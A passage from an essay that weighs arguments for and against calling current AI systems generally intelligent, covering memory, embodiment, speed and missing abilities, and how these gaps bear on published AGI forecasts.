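- **Expert level:** gold-medal results in academic olympiads, solving problems at PhD level in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people achieve.

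The best language models meet the requirements of the first two levels, and hardly any people meet those of the last. According to this argument, if individual people have general intelligence, these models do too.

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks expect the objection that a language model has no body. They reply that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech and was no less intelligent for it. They also note that an octopus can control its eight arms independently. People can't do this, and nobody considers people less generally intelligent as a result.

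The case is strong because it applies one standard to people and machines. Its weakness is that nearly all the evidence comes from conversations and exams. A model could reach the expert level and still be unable to work out a simple new game. That was true of the best models when the article appeared, as their first ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. Astra has since mastered such games, so the case is now stronger on this point. The article's levels still don't test acting under time pressure or controlling a body.

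*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post that responds to the article, objects that it slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Evidence that a model is intelligent in many areas doesn't show that it meets every condition in, say, the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI. Chen and his co-authors could accept this and reply that such definitions measure economic usefulness. According to Johnson, they think industry leaders often demand reliability or instant learning that nobody expects of an individual person.

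### The case against

*A Definition of AGI* has 33 authors, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims about language models. The paper's main evidence against claims of near-human general intelligence concerns memory, not bodies. GPT-5 scored 0% on storing long-term memories, such as remembering what a user said the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues say that developers hide this gap by giving models a very long context, which becomes expensive and fails for work that builds up over days or weeks. They expected no system to reach 100% within a year.

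The 57% figure is for a model that is no longer at the frontier, but the criticism is harder to dismiss. A long context is enough for one unfamiliar game, but an employee has to remember hundreds of such episodes and know which of them matter.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, puts more weight on learning how the physical world works. In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he argued that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice because people and animals have world models, internal models that predict what will happen next. He proposed building machines around them.

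Astra's results weaken one version of this criticism. ARC Prize found that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, which it tracked in its own shorthand. So a system built on a language model can form a usable model of a new world. But the worlds in those games are small grids with exact rules, while spilled water or a crumpled shirt can take countless forms, and the results don't show that Astra could learn to predict those nearly as well.

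The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that moving and reacting in a changing environment was the hard part of intelligence, and that language, expert knowledge and reasoning would be fairly simple once machines could do that. He was right that acting in the world is hard, but language models are evidence that a system can become very good at expert work without first learning to do this.

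ARC Prize also refused to treat Astra's score as proof of AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes the organisation as "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". This lack of evidence doesn't rule out that Astra is an AGI under one of the easier definitions.

### Does a mind need a body?

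The Hawking argument has two reasonable premises: a person who can hardly move can be generally intelligent, and a machine shouldn't have to meet a condition we don't impose on people. Together they show that a system doesn't need a working body at the time of the test, and that failures caused by bad hardware, such as a gripper too wide for a sleeve, shouldn't count against it.

But the argument doesn't show that bodies contribute nothing to the development of intelligence. Hawking could walk and use his hands until he became ill in his early twenties. A person paralysed from birth would be a better example, although that person would still see and hear the world change. A model that misses a change on the screen has a different problem from someone who sees it but can't move.

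Hawking's illness kept his decisions from reaching his muscles, but the AI systems in the BEHAVIOR Challenge often choose the wrong movements for a robot that people can operate well. They are more like a person with healthy hands who can't learn to tie a knot. We might call this person clumsy rather than unintelligent, and Hendrycks and colleagues make roughly this distinction. They exclude movement itself but test some physical understanding, for example by asking which path a zipper should follow to close a suitcase.

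Some of a robot's failures at housework, however, are mistakes of memory or perception, such as forgetting whether it has salted the water or not noticing that it has dropped something. Hawking's case gives no reason to ignore these mistakes just because a robot made them.

### Is a slow mind less intelligent?

Astra solved most of the games in *Gym-Anything-RT* when they paused for it, so most of its failures in live play were not failures to find a good action. Similarly, a chess player who needs a day for each move can still play brilliantly by post. According to Johnson, the San Diego researchers regard speed as something general intelligence may produce, not as part of its definition.

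This argument holds only within limits, because even a mindless method can succeed given unlimited time. A machine that tries one code per second will open a lock with a six-digit code within 12 days, without any intelligence. Legg and Hutter make a similar point about trying a vast number of solutions, so they value an agent that learns from little experience, but they don't penalise it for computing slowly.

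Other researchers do make limited resources part of the definition of intelligence. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses the computer scientist Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". In Wang's view, coping with too little time is part of being intelligent.

Legg and Hutter call such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". They imagine a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a person. Nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. The example shows that using fewer resources doesn't make an agent more intelligent when the results are equal. But it doesn't cover cases where taking too long makes the results worse, as when a driver hits an obstacle while still working out the best route around it.

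Choosing how long to think also takes judgement. A person who sees a glass falling doesn't consider ten ways of catching it. Gemini 3.8 Flash kept rechecking its move in Gomoku until it lost on time. That was a poor decision, and a faster chip would only have reduced the harm it did.

Slowness is therefore a good excuse for failing a task if the model succeeds when given longer, unless it could have produced a good enough answer in time.

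### Can one missing ability disprove generality?

Even a small animal can keep watching a changing scene while it moves. If an AI system lacks an ability that every animal has, it may seem wrong to call the system general.

Whether a gap in one ability rules out near-human general intelligence depends on how a definition combines abilities. A system that scores 100% in nine areas and 0% in a tenth averages 90%, but it fails any definition that requires every area. The definitions from Hendrycks and colleagues, the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus all have such requirements, so a system fails them if it lacks any one of the abilities they list.

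Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticises giving each of the ten areas the same weight. He asks whether a system that can't retain anything new between sessions can count as generally intelligent, even though it loses only 10 points for this. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, and recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total score.

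These gaps don't settle whether AI systems have near-human general intelligence, because someone can lack an ability that many kinds of work require and still be generally intelligent. After a brain operation in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new long-term memories and needed care for the rest of his life, yet he still scored above average on intelligence tests. Most of us would say that he was intelligent but couldn't have held an ordinary office job.

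The premise that AI can't act in time is often too strong as well. Astra won some live games, a robot arm returned table tennis balls, and speech models can listen while they talk, although these systems are worse than people at acting in time. People usually can't make two difficult choices at the same moment either, so it would be unfair to demand that of a machine.

Treating a single benchmark as decisive has a similar problem. Lukas Donkers, who helped develop ARC-AGI-3, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that solving the benchmark wouldn't prove that AGI had arrived, but that AGI hadn't arrived as long as the benchmark remained unsolved. The first claim seems right. The second holds only if people reach the pass mark, because failing a test that most people also fail doesn't show that a system is below human level. The average human tester probably fell well short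 of a full score.

A missing ability counts most against a claim of near-human general intelligence when many other abilities depend on it. A system without lasting memory will struggle with almost any job that takes months to learn, while one that can't control eight arms independently loses very little. Quick reactions are somewhere in between, because they are essential for driving or caring for a toddler but of little use for proving a theorem.

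### What the gaps mean for forecasts

Comparing published forecasts with and without a physical task can't show how much robotics will delay AGI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Metaculus forecasters in February 2026 gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, using the definition that includes the model car. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose definition leaves out physical work, gave a median year of 2050, and its superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) gave 2047.

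The definition without a physical task has the later date, probably because it demands much more office work and because different people made the forecasts. The 2050 figure is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying 80% by one half gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Asking the same people about one definition with and without the physical task would better isolate the effect of robotics.

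AI researchers' forecasts of when AI will match people might not be consistent. In a 2023 survey described by 80,000 Hours, they gave a 25% chance that AI would do every task better or more cheaply than people by the early 2030s. They gave only a 5% chance that it could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, even though that job is made up of such tasks.

Company forecasts can be vague about physical abilities. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Anthropic as expecting "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The quoted passage describes digital work in detail, including reasoning through tasks that last for weeks, but on physical work it mentions only an ability to "interface with the physical world". A system that could operate laboratory equipment but not fold a shirt might fit that description.

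Forecasts of automation are more useful when they separate kinds of work. The gaps would delay automation longest for physical work in places that keep changing. Home care, cleaning, repairs and much of construction need skilled hands, quick reactions and the ability to apply past learning in unfamiliar places, often all at once. The delay would be shorter for warehouse work.

Companies also have to build the robots. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* makes what it calls a naive extrapolation of current production trends to 2031 and gets about 75 million humanoids. More than three billion people work worldwide, so that would be less than one robot for every 40 workers, even if all the robots worked well.

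Live office work, such as emergency dispatch, interpreting at meetings or negotiating by phone, involves no manual work, so AI could be able to do it sooner than jobs that do. Much of Astra's difficulty with live games disappeared when the games ran 16 times slower. If we assume that models of equal ability become twice as fast every year, they would be 16 times faster after four years. They would still need to notice changes and decide when to stop thinking, so speed alone might not be enough for jobs in which mistakes can kill people.

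In programming, mathematics, data analysis and writing, the problem mostly stays the same while the worker thinks, so a proof that takes an hour is worth as much as one that takes a minute. A model can do this work without a body, and its developers can run many copies at once. AI could therefore succeed at text-based research before robots improve. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for this possibility by defining "Recursive AI", a system that carries out all of AI research and development without people, separately from AGI. They write that such systems could arrive before or after AGI.

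80,000 Hours similarly considers Metaculus's definition too strict for predicting when AI could do remote jobs or help with research, because it requires robotic skills. It also considers the definition too lenient, because a system could meet it without being able to carry out long projects or produce new scientific insights.

Many sciences also need experiments. Suppose a chemistry project takes four weeks of reading, analysis and writing and six weeks of laboratory work. If AI reduced the four weeks to almost nothing, the project would still take about six weeks, making it only about 1.7 times faster. Projects in mathematics or software have no laboratory stage, but people may still need time to check the results, and large computer experiments can also take weeks.

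The lack of lasting memory is the gap most likely to hold back text-based research. A researcher remembers which approaches failed last month and why, and gradually gets better at choosing the next one. A model with fixed weights has to reconstruct that knowledge from its notes or context.

Progress in text-based work could also shorten the delay for physical work. Better coding agents, like the one behind the winning entry in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, could speed up robotics software development even before they can handle a dish well themselves. Companies would still have to test the robots in real homes and manufacture durable hands.
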